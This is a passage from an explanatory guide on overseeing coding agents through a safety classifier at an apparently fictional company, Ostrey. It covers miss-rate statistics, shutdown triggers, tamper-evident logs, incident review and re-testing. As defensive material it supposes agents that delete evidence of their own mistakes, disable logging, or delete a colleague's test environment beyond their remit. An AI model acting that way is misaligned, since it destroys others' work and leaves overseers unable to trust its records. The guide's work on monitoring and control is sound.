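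| Users who turned it off | 1 of 40 | Too many false blocks, or a recent outage | More trust, or engineers who now use agents on personal accounts |

The block rate is a poor measure of misses, though people tend to look at it first. If the classifier's real miss rate doubled from 17% to 34%, monthly blocks would fall only from 483 to 466. Nobody would notice, because chance alone often moves a count of that size by 20 or more. A harmless change could be much more visible. If Ostrey named its code server as trusted, false blocks might drop by 180 a month without any loss of safety.

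When the block rate falls, the analyst should check whether the classifier is missing more of the planted tests. If it isn't, the agents are probably attempting fewer dangerous actions or the classifier is making fewer false blocks, and the reviewed blocks will show which. If it is, she should check the old and new test cases separately. A rise in misses among the old cases suggests a problem with the classifier.

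The agents' work can also change while the classifier stays the same, which is one form of *drift*. Ostrey's engineers might spend the spring moving databases, so that deletions go from 3% of actions to 9%. The approval test would then be based on an outdated mix of work. Rao and colleagues describe calls for a performance baseline and for thresholds that trigger a review when a system departs from it. Ostrey should compare each month with the month of approval as well as with the month before, because a slow decline can look normal from one month to the next.

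### When to investigate, restrict or shut down

Ostrey sets its triggers before the first report, for the same reason it set its pass marks before testing. Each trigger needs one person who must act on it.

| Response | Triggers | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 41 or more planted misses in a month, or 109 in three months; false blocks above 0.8%; an unexplained bypass; 4 engineers who have turned the classifier off | The data analyst who validated the classifier | Written findings within 5 working days |
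| Restriction: agents can no longer delete test systems | 51 or more planted misses in a month; more than 14 hours of rebuilding in four weeks; an investigation that misses its deadline | Head of security | The same working day |
| Shutdown: agents become read-only | An agent changes anything outside the test account; someone alters or removes log records; unusable verdicts above 1% for an hour | Engineer on call | 15 minutes, after which the software does it automatically |

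Switching off only the classifier wouldn't count as a shutdown, because the agents could still make changes without it.

The automatic step is needed because agents work while people sleep. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in another NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond.

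Some alarms will be false. If each of the seven measures had a 1-in-40 chance of a false alarm and they varied independently, Ostrey would get at least one false alarm in about 16% of months, or roughly two months a year. An investigation should therefore start with a one-hour check of the obvious causes. If every alarm led straight to a shutdown, managers would soon raise the thresholds.

Before the agents restart, the head of security should confirm that the classifier, the logs, the network rules and the shutdown switch all work. The agencies' guidance recommends similar checks.

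### Logs that nobody can quietly change

OpenAI points out that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing. Codex's logs of prompts and approvals help explain why it happened, and they can show whether the network policy allowed a connection. Ostrey needs both, and it should give every action a number that appears in all the logs. Otherwise an investigator has to match records from several systems by their timestamps. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as a common obstacle.

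An agent with administrator rights could delete the evidence of its own mistake. Auto mode's default policy is to block attempts to disable logging, but a log used to check the classifier shouldn't depend on it for protection. Ostrey should send each record immediately to a separate account where agents and engineers can add records but can't edit or remove them.

The software can also make tampering detectable by calculating a short digital fingerprint of each record and including it in the next one. If someone changes or removes a record, the later fingerprints no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so Ostrey should store the latest fingerprint somewhere else every day. If the chain of records contains only a fingerprint of each message, Ostrey can delete the message text after 30 days, as its privacy rules require, and still check the chain.

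Ostrey's coverage check shows whether the software recorded every action, which none of the above does. It also supplies the bypass figure for the monthly report.

Official guidance is still developing, so for now Ostrey has to choose its own log format and thresholds. A bulletin on NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says future work includes updating the agency's incident-response guide and studying monitoring and evidence collection. MeriTalk says the work could also lead to changes in NIST's guide to managing logs.

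### Reviewing an incident

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to "tidy up the old test environments", and the classifier allows it to delete one that a colleague was using. Ostrey's first internal job is to save the classifier's exact input before it is deleted at 30 days. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes in its account of the workshop that varying answers make incidents hard to reproduce. Any legal duty to report an incident has its own deadline.

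The reviewers then send the saved input to the same version of the classifier 20 times. If it allows the deletion every time, it consistently misreads this kind of request, and a clearer policy or more context may help. If it allows the deletion only twice, it usually gets the case right, so rewording the policy may change little, and a fixed rule against deleting another engineer's environment would be more reliable.

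They should also search the log for similar cases, such as other sessions where a user asked for a tidy-up and the agent deleted something that belonged to someone else. One reported incident may lead them to several misses that nobody noticed. They should also find out why the agent had permission to delete a colleague's environment at all, since removing that permission may prevent more harm than any change to the classifier. Under Ostrey's privacy rules, managers can't treat the review as a disciplinary file, which should also make engineers more willing to report incidents.

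Ostrey should send the case to its vendor, which can check whether other customers have the same problem. Ostrey also wants to hear about misses that other customers find. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop found that contracts need stronger terms on incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities, so Ostrey could ask for a fixed deadline for these notifications when it renews its contract.

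### New test cases and re-approval

The case of the deleted test environment belongs in the regression set, not the held-out test, because the builders will study it in detail while they fix the problem. Someone who isn't a builder should then write several new cases with the same mistake, perhaps involving a shared folder or a scheduled job, and keep them hidden from the builders for use in the next held-out test.

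A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody reads the cases. Ostrey's test for production deletions has 463 cases and allows up to 3 misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2%, which is too high, has about a 1.7% chance of passing by luck. If the builders tested 20 such versions and the results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be nearly 30%. Versions of the same classifier share many mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still rise with every attempt.

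Ostrey can limit this by using each sealed set for one approval decision and then moving it to the development set. Until the set is moved, the builders should learn only whether the classifier passed. Replacing 463 cases at ten minutes each takes about 77 hours every three months. If that is too much, Ostrey can request approval less often for the actions that need a test this large.

There is no agreed interval for re-approval. Participants in NIST's workshops were still asking how often to re-evaluate a system and whether to do so on set dates or after certain events. Ostrey's approval lapses on a fixed date, or sooner if there is a major change or a shutdown.

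At each renewal, the chief operating officer should compare what happened with the predictions in the last approval. Ostrey accepted 50 to 170 hours of rebuilding a year, or roughly 12 to 42 a quarter. If engineers spent 60 hours rebuilding in a quarter, at least one assumption in the safety case was wrong, and she should find out which before signing again. If they spent only 2, the agents may be attempting fewer dangerous actions than expected, or the engineers may have stopped recording the repairs.

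By the first renewal, on 15 March, the classifier will have been in wide use for only four weeks. The chief operating officer could reasonably extend the approval for another three months on that evidence, but she will have little basis for a longer extension or for giving the classifier more to decide.
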